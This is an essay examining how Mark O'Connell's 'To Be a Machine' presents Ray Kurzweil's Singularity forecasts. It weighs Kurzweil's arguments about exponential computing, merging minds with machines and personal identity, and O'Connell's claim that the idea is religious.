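# Mark O'Connell on Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity in "To Be a Machine"

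## What does Kurzweil mean by the Singularity?

*To Be a Machine* (2017) is the first book by Mark O'Connell, an Irish journalist who lives in Dublin. It is about transhumanism, a movement whose members believe that people can and should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of body and mind. The book won the 2018 Wellcome Book Prize, according to The Irish Times' *Mark O’Connell wins £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize for ‘To Be a Machine’*. "I am not a transhumanist," O'Connell writes in the opening chapter, which also appears as Science Focus' *What does it mean to be a machine?*, but he admits some sympathy with the movement's starting point, that human existence is "a suboptimal system". He had long held that opinion in an abstract way, but came to feel it when his son was born and he saw how fragile the child was.

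Transhumanists have no single creed, but O'Connell thinks they share a mechanistic view of human life, in which a person is a kind of device and has something like a duty to become a better one. This view leads easily to the idea that people should merge with machines. In a longer extract from the chapter at the bookseller AbeBooks, O'Connell says transhumanism can be seen as an emancipation from biology or as "a final and total enslavement to technology". The inventor Ray Kurzweil has given the idea of merging its best-known form, which O'Connell discusses in a chapter called "A Short Note on the Singularity". *To Be A Machine by Mark O’Connell* (Harris, 2017) lists it as the fifth chapter, just before "Talkin' AI Existential Risk Blues", which is about the fear that AI could wipe humanity out.

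### From cheaper computing to merged minds

Kurzweil began forecasting technology because he needed to know what computers would be able to do by the time his inventions were ready to sell. Those inventions included a reading machine for the blind and, after a challenge from Stevie Wonder, a synthesiser that imitated orchestral instruments, as The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* recounts. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that most inventions fail because of bad timing, and he defined the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts more specifically that people will connect their brains to AI and multiply their mental power by millions. Other writers use the word mainly for machines surpassing people, but Kurzweil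 expects people to advance with the machines.

Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use the current generation of computers to design the next, so each advance makes the following one easier, and the computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially, multiplying by a roughly constant factor in each equal period. In 2005 Kurzweil added that a technology attracts more money as it gets cheaper, so the rate of growth should itself slowly increase. He told Science Friday that Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking, is one episode in a longer run that began with relays and went on through single transistors to integrated circuits. When transistors can shrink no further, he expects another technology to take over. He infers this from past transitions, and much depends on it, because the law of accelerating returns,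 unlike a law of physics, holds only as long as engineers keep finding successors.

Kurzweil thinks people misjudge exponential growth because a short piece of the curve looks like a straight line. He illustrates this with a lake where lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 per cent of the water when the owner goes on holiday. After seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, they cover the whole lake and have killed the fish.

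Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with its own way of storing and processing information, and each the product of the one before. In the first epoch, physics and chemistry, the structure of atoms holds the information. In the second, biology, DNA holds it. The third brings animals with brains, which store information in patterns of neurons. The fourth, where he places humanity now, brings technology, which stores it in hardware and software. The Singularity begins in the fifth, when human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, which Kurzweil named "The Universe Wakes Up" in 2005, intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns ordinary matter into what he calls computronium, matter organised to compute as densely as possible.

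To show that the pace keeps rising, Kurzweil took milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and plotted the time between each one and the next. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line. He expected sceptics to accuse him of picking the points, so he combined fifteen lists from different sources and got much the same line. This answers the charge of personal bias, but it is less useful against a bias that all the list-makers share, such as people's tendency to remember the last few centuries in far more detail than the last few billion years.

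Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029. His yardstick is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a human. In 2005 he predicted this for the end of the 2020s because he estimated that machines the size of a personal computer would have enough raw power to emulate human intelligence by about 2020, and that good software models of that intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, helped by brain scanning. In 2024 he kept the same date, though his examples of progress now included GPT-4 and Gemini, language models that owe little to brain scans.

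On this timetable, people in the 2030s link the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. Digital circuits run at several billion cycles per second, compared with several hundred for neurons. The machine part of the mind also grows while the biological part stays much the same size, so the machine part soon does most of the thinking. In 2005 Kurzweil imagined that nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, would make the connection from inside the brain's capillaries.

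Cheap computing helps Kurzweil's argument least at this step. A cheap processor is of no use to a neocortex until somebody finds a safe way to connect the two, and chip prices don't measure progress in neurosurgery. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a sceptical review of the 2024 book, remarks that the timetable leaves little more than a dozen years to overcome "all our ignorance and all our squeamishness".

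By 2045 the extension of the mind reaches "many millions-fold", and that is the Singularity. A small calculation shows how much of this the price curve can supply. Kurzweil's current figure is that computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. It agrees with another number in the same book, an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, which works out at some thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years. From 2026 to 2045 there are 19 years, or 228 months:

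gain = 2^(228/16) = 2^14.25 ≈ 19,500

So a dollar in 2045 would buy roughly 19,500 times as much computing as a dollar in 2026, if the pace holds. The gain depends heavily on the doubling time. Doubling every year, Kurzweil's rough figure for information technologies in 2005, would multiply computing per dollar by about 524,000 over the same 19 years, while doubling every two years would multiply it by about 720.

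A millionfold gain would take twenty doublings, or nearly 27 years at sixteen months each. Falling prices between 2026 and 2045 can therefore supply only part of the gain Kurzweil predicts. The rest has to come from somewhere else, such as better software or the gains engineers have already made. This does not refute Kurzweil, because he is comparing an extended mind with a bare brain, not the prices of 2045 with those of 2026.

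### Why the word is a metaphor

None of these numbers is or ever will be infinite. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. An exponential function such as 2^t, by contrast, has a finite value at every date, however remote. So does the faster "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil described in 2005, in which the growth rate also grows.

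Kurzweil acknowledges this in both books. In 2024 he reminds readers that he uses the term as a metaphor for "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current level of intelligence". The metaphor comes from the black hole, which nobody can see into from outside. On this account, the break in history exists only for people with unaided brains, because he thinks those who enhance themselves along the way will adapt quickly enough to keep up.

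An exponential curve has no special point at which growth turns explosive. Kurzweil calls such a point the "knee of the curve", but its position depends on the scale of the graph, and it disappears on logarithmic graphs like the ones he prints. Since the shape of the curve doesn't single out 2045, the date must come from a comparison with the capacity of the human brain and a judgement about how large a multiple of that capacity would amount to a rupture. Someone who accepted every data point could still put the Singularity in 2035 or 2070.

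### A forecast, a claim about identity and a claim about value

Kurzweil's thesis combines three claims that need separate support. The first is a forecast that machines will surpass human beings at nearly every mental task. The second is a claim about identity, that people can merge with those machines and remain themselves. The third is a value judgment that this would be good.

Kurzweil's wording makes his separate claims hard to tell apart. When he predicts the growth of "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence", he uses "our" to assume, without argument, that this intelligence would still be us. Even if laboratories build machines that out-think everybody, nobody might ever find a way to join one to a brain. Or somebody might find a way, but the result might not be the same person. No fact about the price of computing rules out either case.

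Kurzweil, who calls himself a "patternist", has an argument for the identity claim. He points out that the particles in a human body change within weeks while the pattern they form carries on, so what matters about a person is the pattern. In the 2024 book, as The New Republic quotes it, he compares the information in a mind to a picture file, which looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a flash drive. But a file can be copied more than once. Two copies of one person's pattern would have an equal claim to be that person and yet would be two people, so having the same pattern cannot be enough to make someone the same person. A patternist might answer that a merger is gradual and leaves only one successor, as ordinary ageing does.

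The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that making changes gradually is enough to preserve the person. "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you," she writes in a passage that appears in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). Kurzweil says in the same feature that humans made these machines, that the machines are "a way of us expanding who we are", and that expanding how we think is what defines humans. This may be fair as a description of the species, but it doesn't address Schneider's worry about the individual who gets the implant. A civilisation could remain human by Kurzweil's definition even if none of its original members had survived the changes.

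The value claim is also independent of the others. A person might survive the merger intact and find life worse, for instance because somebody else controls the part of their mind that runs in the cloud. The New Republic's reviewer complains that Kurzweil worries very little about what the states and rich individuals who pay for this technology might want from it. Kurzweil argues that merging is "a means to a higher end" because people would at last be able to act on their values, and death would no longer take away the things that give life its meaning. But he does not think a good outcome follows automatically from his forecast. In 2005 he called the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warned that it would also give people more power to act on their destructive inclinations, and in 2024 he wrote that if humanity fails to meet the challenges "our very survival is in question".

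Kurzweil makes all three claims in one passage of the 2005 book, which the Dublin Review of Books quotes in its review of O'Connell. He predicts that people will control their own mortality and live as long as they want, and that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of their intelligence will be "trillions of times more powerful" than unaided human intelligence. The review misquotes the last figure. Kurzweil wrote "trillions of trillions of times", which is a trillion times larger, and he repeats it some twenty pages later, so it is not a misprint. If a dollar's worth of hardware matched a brain in 2029 and then doubled in power every sixteen months, it would be about ten thousand trillion times as powerful as a brain by 2100, which is far above the misquoted figure and far below the real one.

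The quotation also leaves out a parenthesis, which is the more serious omission for a reader of O'Connell. In it, Kurzweil adds that saying we will live as long as we want is "a subtly different statement from saying we will live forever". Strictly, then, he offers people control over when they die, not immortality. He was less careful in the subtitle of *Fantastic Voyage*, an earlier book he wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, which is *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

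### The dates in 2026

In the Science Friday interview about the 2024 book, Kurzweil said that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, the first of his two dates, but that he was "sticking with" 2045 for the second. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that in a talk at MIT in October 2025 he again gave 2045 as the date for the full merger of people and machines and a millionfold expansion of intelligence. If he is right about both dates, machines will catch up with people at least sixteen years before the two fully merge.

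His position in 2026 is the same. According to a June notice from the Lifeboat Foundation, *Ray Kurzweil Predicts AI Will Change Humanity Completely by 2030* (2026), he explains in an interview why 2029 now looks increasingly conservative. In September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still expects the AI by about 2029 and the millionfold gain by 2045. Orf (2026) repeated the forecast in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a November article in a Croatian newspaper, which put the Singularity within 19 years.

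## How does O'Connell present Kurzweil and the promise of merging with machines?

O'Connell explains in The Ringer's *Mark O’Connell’s Journey Among the Immortalists* that he never interviewed Kurzweil, who "wasn't into talking". He worked from Kurzweil's writing and from film. In *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk*, a podcast with Gaffney (2017), he called *The Singularity Is Near* a "very strange but fascinating book" and discussed two scenes from a documentary about its author. In the first, Kurzweil talks about his grief for his dead father. In the next, he looks out at the sea and talks about how much computation goes on in the moving water. O'Connell, who has a doctorate in English literature, remarks that the sea stands for death and eternity in literature and myth, and he finds it "strange and slightly moving" that Kurzweil sees computation there instead. This is a good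 critical reading, but it relies partly on the film-maker's decision to put the two scenes side by side.

### The deadpan voice

O'Connell usually restates a transhumanist idea in a calm, slightly official voice, without objecting to it, until the reader notices what the idea takes for granted. The Dublin Review of Books admires his use of "traditionally" when he describes the plan to extract minds from the flesh "in which they have traditionally been embedded". The word makes having a body sound like an old custom that people might drop. He treats Kurzweil's last epoch the same way. After 14 billion years of "sitting around uselessly", he writes, the universe will "finally be turned to account" as a data processor. Kurzweil does want to put idle matter to work, and the word "uselessly" exposes the assumption that a star's proper job is to compute.

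In a remark about all six epochs, quoted in The Stinging Fly, O'Connell writes that Kurzweil "takes a goal-oriented approach to cosmology" and imposes on the universe "a kind of corporate project-management structure", with "key deliverables across deep time". A deliverable is something a team must produce at one stage of a project so that the next can begin, and the epochs fit that pattern closely. Chemistry produces DNA, DNA produces brains, brains produce technology, and technology joins with brains so that intelligence can fill the cosmos.

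Brains came before computers and made them possible, but O'Connell's joke is about the further claim that brains existed for the sake of computers. Natural selection doesn't support that claim, because animals with brains spread by leaving more offspring at the time, whatever their descendants would build hundreds of millions of years later. The joke would misrepresent Kurzweil if he had meant only that brains came first, but The New York Review of Books quotes him calling the spread of intelligence through all matter "the purpose of the universe", and also of our lives.

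A project also needs somebody who wants the result. In *The Great Hard Drive in the Sky*, Beckman asks what a universe-sized computer would be processing, and why. Kurzweil's answer is greater intelligence and knowledge. People who value knowledge for its own sake may accept this, but neither the fossil record nor the price of chips supports it. Beckman's joke doesn't undermine Kurzweil's forecast, since machines could overtake people by 2029 even if the universe had no purpose.

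### Does the merger appeal only to people who think they are machines?

O'Connell would object to merging with machines even if it were possible. In *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?*, O'Connell (2017) puts plausibility aside and writes that a total merger still "was not a concept I could ever see myself getting behind". The philosopher John Gray (2017), in *Dear Google, please solve death*, complains that O'Connell never says why and treats a report of his feelings as enough to validate his doubts. This is a little harsh. O'Connell does have arguments, but they vary widely in strength and are scattered through the book and the interviews he gave about it.

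O'Connell argues that Kurzweil's future attracts only people who already hold the mechanistic view. His example on the podcast with Gaffney is Elon Musk's plan for a "neural lace", a mesh of tiny electronics over the brain that would let people merge with AI before it makes them obsolete. O'Connell replies that AI can make people obsolete only if computing is what gives them worth. In The Millions' *Mark O’Connell Doesn’t Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he adds that people who measure themselves this way are "always going to lose to machines in the end". Merging would not obviously save them, because Kurzweil himself expects the machine part of a merged mind to soon do most of the thinking. By this measure, the biological part would then be worth almost nothing.

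The argument is too strong as a claim about who could want such technology. Laura Deming, who co-founded a fund for research on ageing, traces her interest to a grandmother who could no longer play with her, according to The New Atlantis' *Lives of the Immortalists*. O'Connell, after booking an extra hotel night by mistake, wondered whether a technological boost to his memory might be useful, as Literary Hub recounts. Neither needed a theory of human nature to see the appeal. The argument is more convincing against a total merger. Someone who gives up the whole body for hardware has to believe that nothing important is left behind, and the mechanistic view is the most obvious reason to believe it.

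None of this shows that the mechanistic view is wrong. An unsigned reader's review, *To Be a Machine* (2018), defends it, arguing that the mind is a product of the physical brain, that all sensible people accept this, and that once they do, most of the barriers to a transhuman future disappear, given enough time. The last step needs more argument, because a person can believe that brains produce minds and still doubt that anything other than a brain could do it, just as nobody expects a computer model of a stomach to digest food.

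### The paradox about materialism

O'Connell's most philosophical objection is to the same step from brain to hardware. He finds "a strange paradox" in the idea of simulating a mind. The idea starts from "an absolute materialism", in which the mind arises from physical things interacting, but ends in a conviction that "mind and matter are separate, or separable", as he writes in a passage in the Dublin Review of Books. Gray makes much the same charge, and contrasts the transhumanists with the Roman poet Lucretius, who believed the mind was material and died with the body.

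Functionalists can reply that what makes something a pain or a memory is what causes it and what it causes, not what it is made of. O'Connell interviewed Randal Koene, whose organisation Carboncopies works towards emulating whole brains. The New Atlantis explains Koene's idea by comparison with music, which stays the same on a CD or in an MP3 file. A recording always needs some physical carrier, but it can move from one to another. A mind might also always depend on matter without depending on neurons. The word "separable" could mean this, or it could mean that a mind could exist with no matter at all. Only the second claim contradicts materialism, and uploading doesn't require it.

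One of Gray's points even helps the functionalists. He notes that uploaded minds would need computers and networks, and that destroying these would destroy the minds. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects to live forever in the cloud, but it also implies that an uploaded mind would be as material as one that depends on a brain. Gabrielle Bellot, who shares much of O'Connell's discomfort, also writes in Literary Hub that mapping a brain is not necessarily dualist, meaning that it doesn't require treating mind and matter as two different things.

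So there is no contradiction, although functionalism may still be false. Gray wonders whether the thing in the computer would be a conscious mind or "just a spectral app". We could not tell from its behaviour, because a perfect emulation would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. Uploading also looks very hard in practice, though that doesn't mean it makes no sense. O'Connell notes that "brains constantly reorganise themselves" as a result of experience, so an emulation would have to copy how a brain changes as well as its wiring on the day of the scan. The Irish Times reports that one sceptical neuroscientist told O'Connell a brain is less like a collection of data than like a shoal of fish.

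### Love, selfhood and the body

In Pittsburgh, O'Connell stayed with a group of biohackers, people who implant electronic devices under their own skin. He told them that his love for his son was "a bodily experience, a mammalian phenomenon". In a passage that the Dublin Review of Books reproduces, he writes that when he held the boy he felt the slender bones of his shoulders and "a quickening of the machinery of the heart". Elsewhere in the book he says that he never loved his wife and son more "than when I thought of them as mammals". He also had a strong feeling that there was "no distinction between 'me' and my body".

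Tim Cannon, the group's leader, had once carried a sensor the size of a mobile phone in his arm. According to The New Atlantis, he answered that he knew those feelings too but was not attached to any part of his body. Cannon has a point, because the fact that human love works through bodies doesn't show that it needs the particular flesh it works through now. A parent with an artificial heart still loves their child. A functionalist can go further and count touch, hormones and heartbeat as part of the pattern to copy. But then anyone who hoped to move a person by copying only the information in the brain would also have to supply a body and, presumably, someone for that person to hold.

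This objection applies less to Kurzweil than O'Connell implies. O'Connell describes the Singularity as a bodiless existence as pure information, but Kurzweil expected in 2005 that people would still have bodies, though redesigned and often virtual ones. His merger also begins with a living brain that connects to the cloud. However, the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that people who want to match the speed of machines "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". If he is right, Kurzweil's merger could still end with nothing biological left.

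The argument from embodiment therefore doesn't prove that nobody could survive the loss of the body. It has more force against the claim that the merger would be good. When The Irish Times asked O'Connell whether he would like to live forever in a computer, he said "I would rather be dead" and admitted that he couldn't "quite intellectually justify it". He also asked "What is the appeal of that?" about the transhumanist who floats through space collecting knowledge, in Next Big Idea Club's *Would You Become a Computer If It Meant You Could Live Forever?*. These are only one man's reactions, but they are relevant evidence here, because a person could survive the merger and still lose most of what they had wanted to stay alive for.

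### Clockwork, steam and software

O'Connell also distrusts comparing minds to computers because of the comparison's history. He cites a paper by the computer scientist John Daugman, who observes that people tend to describe themselves in terms of the leading technology of their time. The New Atlantis lists the examples. Ancient waterworks inspired the theory of the four humours, the bodily fluids that physicians thought governed health and temperament. Renaissance writers pictured people as clockwork, and Freud's unconscious builds up pressure like a steam engine. O'Connell told The Irish Times that treating the mind as the latest machine is a recurring "category error".

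The pattern is a good reason for caution, because if every age has mistaken its best machine for a model of the mind, ours may be doing the same. But earlier failures don't show that the next comparison will fail, and some comparisons with machines have turned out well. The heart, for example, really is a pump. O'Connell weakens the argument further in The Millions, where he says that all language is metaphorical and that the computer is in one sense "as good as any" way of thinking about ourselves. If so, the comparison can't be wrong just because it is a metaphor. He would need to name something that minds do and computation cannot, which he can't get from the history of technology.

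### Replacing the brain a piece at a time

Some transhumanists told O'Connell that they wanted a final liberation from the body. He found this hard to see "as anything other than annihilation" (quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *To Be a Machine by Mark O’Connell*). Kurzweil's best answer to this fear is gradual replacement. Chalmers distinguishes it from the other route to a nonbiological mind, scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer. Scanning brings back the problem of two copies with an equal claim. In 2005 Kurzweil imagined learning one morning that technicians had copied him overnight and no longer needed his old body, and he conceded that he might object.

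He therefore considered a slower procedure. A surgeon replaces a small part of the brain with a device that does the same work, and the patient wakes up feeling no different, as people with cochlear implants do. The surgeon then replaces other parts one by one until no neurons remain. Nobody seems to vanish at any step, and the procedure doesn't create a second person.

The difficulty is that many harmless steps can add up to harm. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, yet after enough removals there is no heap. Kurzweil himself saw that gradual replacement might also be the end of him, since it produces the same result as the overnight copy, which he had not accepted as himself. He fell back on his patternist point that the body replaces its own material. But the body replaces its parts with more of the same kind, and Kurzweil wants a mind millions of times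 more powerful than the one he started with. Even if like-for-like replacement is safe, the enlargement that worries Susan Schneider may not be.

The argument also assumes functionalism, the view that the right signals are enough for consciousness. If a device could pass on a neuron's signals while adding nothing to consciousness, the patient would still report that all was well, because the devices would produce the same speech. O'Connell's complaint about the mechanistic view therefore still holds, because the promise of surviving the merger persuades mainly people who already accept that view of a person.

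### A sympathetic sceptic

O'Connell sympathizes with the wish to escape death. He told Vice that the book came out of a "weird identification" with transhumanists, since ageing and death also seemed to him "an inadmissible reality". When his small son began asking about death, the boy's mother told him that the people in his father's book expected to abolish it, and suggested that he might be spared. O'Connell told The Irish Times that "it worked".

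He also admits his limits, saying in The Millions that he could tell himself on a gut level that a claim was insane, but "didn't have the skill set to rationally pick apart these arguments". This tormented him for a while, until he decided that the subject might need a more literary sensibility. His lack of technical skill helps explain why his case is strongest on what people value and weakest on what could be built. Dillon (2017), in *To Be a Machine*, thinks O'Connell uses his ignorance to coax "intimacies as well as arguments" out of the people he meets. He never met Kurzweil, so he had no chance to do this with him.

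The Dublin Review of Books wanted O'Connell to "dig deeper" into the philosophy and especially the ethics. The Los Angeles Review of Books thought his transhumanists "read like caricatures", although Beckman praised him for portraying them vividly and fairly.

The most interesting complaint comes from Olga Rachello's review in The New Atlantis. Transhumanists tend to assume that a human being must be either an animal or a machine, and she wished that O'Connell had spent more pages on a third possibility. Her criticism applies to his line about mammals, which chooses "animal" over "machine" without questioning whether those are the only options. She finds hints of a third possibility in the book, such as the mixture of cruelty and empathy in people's laughter when a robot falls over. Another hint comes from O'Connell's account of Kurzweil, who thinks the distinctive human quality is "our constant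 yearning for a transcendence of our physical and mental limitations". Neither animals nor machines have this yearning, and Kurzweil thinks it leads straight to merging with machines. Anyone who defends the body against him has to explain why the yearning should stop short of replacing the body.

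## Is the Singularity a religious idea, as O'Connell says?

O'Connell thinks this yearning is much older than computers. In a passage that The Stinging Fly quotes, he writes that he could hear "the murmur of ancient ideas" beneath the transhumanists' talk of future technologies. Most of these ideas belong to Christian eschatology, the doctrine of how history ends and what follows.

### The parallels

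Kurzweil's Singularity divides history in two, as the end of the world does in Christian prophecy. O'Connell compares it to the Rapture, when many American evangelicals believe Christ will take the faithful up from the earth. Nicole Clark, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, found this comparison elegant. A First Things writer had already made it in *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011), published on the eve of a much-publicised date for the Second Coming. The writer asked whether the Singularity was "merely a materialist version of the Rapture", since believers in each expect it at a specific moment. The comparison is loose, though, because the Rapture comes in an instant and leaves unbelievers behind, while Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines gradually from the 2030s on and predicts no day of judgement.

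Kurzweil also promises victory over death, even for people who have already died. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), he keeps fifty boxes of his dead father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine these papers with DNA from his father's grave and memories that nanobots collect from his own brain to make a program he can talk to. Christians expect the resurrection to bring back the same person. Kurzweil admits that philosophers could deny that the program is his father, but thinks it would be "more like my father than my father would be" if he had lived.

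In a passage from the Dublin Review of Books, O'Connell calls Kurzweil's last epoch, when intelligence fills the cosmos, a "messianic vision". In this vision, he writes, machine intelligence will "redeem the universe of its incalculable stupidity". He is joking, with the computer as saviour and stupidity in the place of sin, but Kurzweil goes nearly as far in earnest. In a dialogue in his 2005 book, Bill Gates asks him whether there is a God in his religion. "Not yet, but there will be," Kurzweil answers, because a universe full of intelligence will wake up, and that is "about as close to God as I can imagine".

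O'Connell calls Kurzweil's outlook "a kind of computational pantheism" and "an algorithmic immanence". Pantheists believe that God and the universe are the same thing, and immanence means that the divine is present within the world, not above it. Both phrases suit Kurzweil, who looks at the sea and talks about how much it computes. But pantheists believe the universe is already divine, whereas in Kurzweil's view it becomes so only through engineering.

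The remaining parallel is release from the body. O'Connell compares this hope to Gnosticism, a family of early religious teachings in which divine spirits are trapped in evil matter and escape through knowledge. The Humanist's review, also titled *To Be a Machine*, calls this comparison closer to the truth than calling transhumanism a "materialist religion". It fits the biohacker who asked O'Connell to imagine the anxiety of people for whom no body is the right one, but it fits Kurzweil badly. He expects people to keep bodies of some kind, and in 2005 he said that he found transcendence "in the world of matter and energy". He wants to fill all matter with mind, not escape it as a Gnostic would. O'Connell's two comparisons therefore conflict, because in one the universe is a god and in the other it is a prison.

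O'Connell calls the habit of thought behind all this "magical rationalism", which The Stinging Fly's reviewer explains as reason in the service of unreasonable beliefs. Kurzweil's plan for his father shows how it can work. Computing gets cheaper every year, a person is a pattern of information, and fifty boxes hold a lot of information. Each step has some merit, and together they lead Kurzweil to expect to talk to his dead father.

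In the book, O'Connell writes that Enlightenment rationalism, taken to extremes, "disappeared into the dark matter of faith". He reused the sentence, slightly altered, in his review of Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* for The New York Review of Books. In the review, he calls Kurzweil "a kind of business casual John of Patmos", referring to the man who wrote the Book of Revelation, and says transhumanists want redemption "not through God but through technology". O'Connell links this to an 1810 essay by Heinrich von Kleist, who suggested that people who lost their innocence by eating from the tree of knowledge could regain it only by eating from it again.

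### A shared story, a shared need or a common ancestry

Two sets of beliefs can contain the same story, satisfy the same need, or be historically related, with one descending from the other. Evidence for one of these relationships is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, two peoples may both tell of a great flood because both live beside rivers, even if their stories have no common source.

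O'Connell describes well the story that religion and the Singularity share, although the parts about judgement and the evil of matter don't fit Kurzweil. He also makes a fair case that they meet the same need, using Kurzweil's grief for his father and the promise that comforted O'Connell's own small son. The Stinging Fly's reviewer notices that the boy's post-Catholic parents were falling back on the kind of comfort they had supposedly given up. But wanting not to die doesn't make a belief religious, since people take antibiotics for the same reason.

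Meghan O'Gieblyn's essay *God in the Machine* (2017) offers better evidence of this need, because she felt it both as a believer and after she lost her faith. She read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2006, a few years after leaving Bible school. Her teachers had divided history into "dispensations", stages in which God reveals his truth, and had told her that she was living in the second-to-last one. When she stopped believing, she missed that story more than she missed God. Kurzweil gave her another story that ended in redemption, and she carried his book everywhere but hid it in public. She writes that transhumanism promises to restore "the transcendent hopes that science itself has obliterated".

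O'Gieblyn makes the two schemes seem slightly more alike than they are. She recalls that Kurzweil put the present in the fifth of his epochs, which would make it second to last in both schemes, but he puts it in the fourth. She had also just lost her religion, so we can't learn from her experience what draws an engineer who never had one.

She also argues that transhumanism descends from religious ideas. The word "transhuman" appeared in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes the change in the poet's flesh as he rises into heaven. In the late nineteenth century Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic, proposed that people should use knowledge and common labour to raise the dead. The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin predicted in 1949 that a global network of machines would let human minds merge and finally unite with God at an "Omega Point". His friend Julian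 Huxley then developed a secular version of this idea and called it transhumanism.

Teilhard's influence on Huxley is well supported, because the two men knew each other and Huxley built on the priest's ideas, but the link from Huxley to Kurzweil's forecast is not well supported. Becker instead traces the Singularity through the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge had noticed the resemblance to religion. In 1986 he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that evidence for a singularity was arriving just as the approach of the year 2000 was stirring up religious interest in great events. So transhumanism seems to have religious origins, though the forecast at its centre has mostly mathematical ones.

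Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, makes a stronger claim. He calls the ideas of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "Apocalyptic AI" and says that they result from Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) defines Apocalyptic AI by four features. Apocalyptic AI writers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated because brains learn slowly and then die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to end this alienation, and they expect people to enter it by uploading their minds. Ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation follow the same pattern: good people suffer in an evil world until God replaces it with a pure kingdom and gives them angelic bodies.

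This list is more exact than anything O'Connell offers, because a reader can check each author against it. Moravec fits it better than Kurzweil, whose merger starts with a living brain. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) uses Japan to argue that religion shapes such stories. When Japanese factories installed their early robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. In a culture where objects can be sacred, people welcomed robots into ordinary life and had less need for a story about escaping into them. This fits Geraci's argument, but Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion, and comparing two countries can't show which difference mattered.

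Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion whose *Virtual Immortality* appeared in German in 2004 and in English in 2021, finds more varied origins. They include Teilhard, Enlightenment ideas of progress, theories of evolution and entropy, and what the philosopher Günther Anders called "Promethean shame", people's feeling of inferiority to their own machines. Krüger points out religious parallels without calling the movement a religion. His account seems the easiest to defend, since the law of accelerating returns plainly owes more to Moore's law than to the Book of Revelation. O'Connell writes of transhumanism's "obvious religious foundations", but other people did most of the historical work behind that phrase.

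### Kurzweil's answer and the reviewers' complaints

The writer George Gilder had already described Kurzweil's views as a substitute for lost religious faith, and Kurzweil replied in the seventh chapter of his 2005 book. He concedes "at least apparent similarities" but says that he was trying to time his inventions, not looking for an alternative to religion. For him the Singularity is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". A few pages later he tells Gates "we need a new religion", though one without a charismatic leader. The two statements are consistent, because he thinks he reached the forecast by studying trends and then found that it bore on questions that religions had tried to answer, above all death.

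According to Becker, Kurzweil has also named his father's death in 1970 as the original reason for his interest in future technology. Grief may have led him to the subject, with chip prices later providing his method. He could have this motive and still have good evidence, so his claims have to be judged on the evidence.

Some people who see religion in Kurzweil's ideas welcome it. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, the Mormon transhumanist Cannon (2014) treats Kurzweil as evidence that religion is evolving rather than dying out. Cannon adds that Kurzweil was already a successful inventor but became widely known as a thinker only after he began to use religious language.

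The Humanist's reviewer has a different complaint, that O'Connell's answer to transhumanism is "a rather conventional one". It is, since Geraci and First Things had both given it years earlier. The reviewer doesn't think O'Connell is wrong, only that he would be surprised how many transhumanists take the point for granted. O'Gieblyn thinks few of them would admit it. The reviewer and O'Gieblyn may have met different transhumanists, or some transhumanists may joke about the resemblance to religion without accepting that their ideas came from a church.

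Clark objected to what she called O'Connell's "heavy-handedness in the arena of religion". Apart from the Rapture and a promise of immortality, she saw little in common between religion and transhumanism, and she suspected him of wanting an excuse to show off his reading. She preferred another parallel, that both ask people to put their faith in something unproven. But every forecast, including a weather forecast, is unproven until its date arrives. It would be stronger evidence of religious faith if transhumanists went on believing whatever happened.

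### Can a religious idea also be true?

None of these comparisons shows that Kurzweil is wrong. People prayed for protection from smallpox for centuries before vaccination provided it, and that was no reason to doubt the vaccine. But the resemblance is a reason to check his work more carefully, because people are easily convinced of what they badly want. O'Connell makes a related point in the Kirsch essay, where he finds something "undeniably self-flattering" in the idea of an imminent apocalypse because it puts our generation at the centre of history. He accepts that someone who writes books on such subjects is open to the same charge. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and takes large numbers of supplements to live until the Singularity, would be 97 in 2045.

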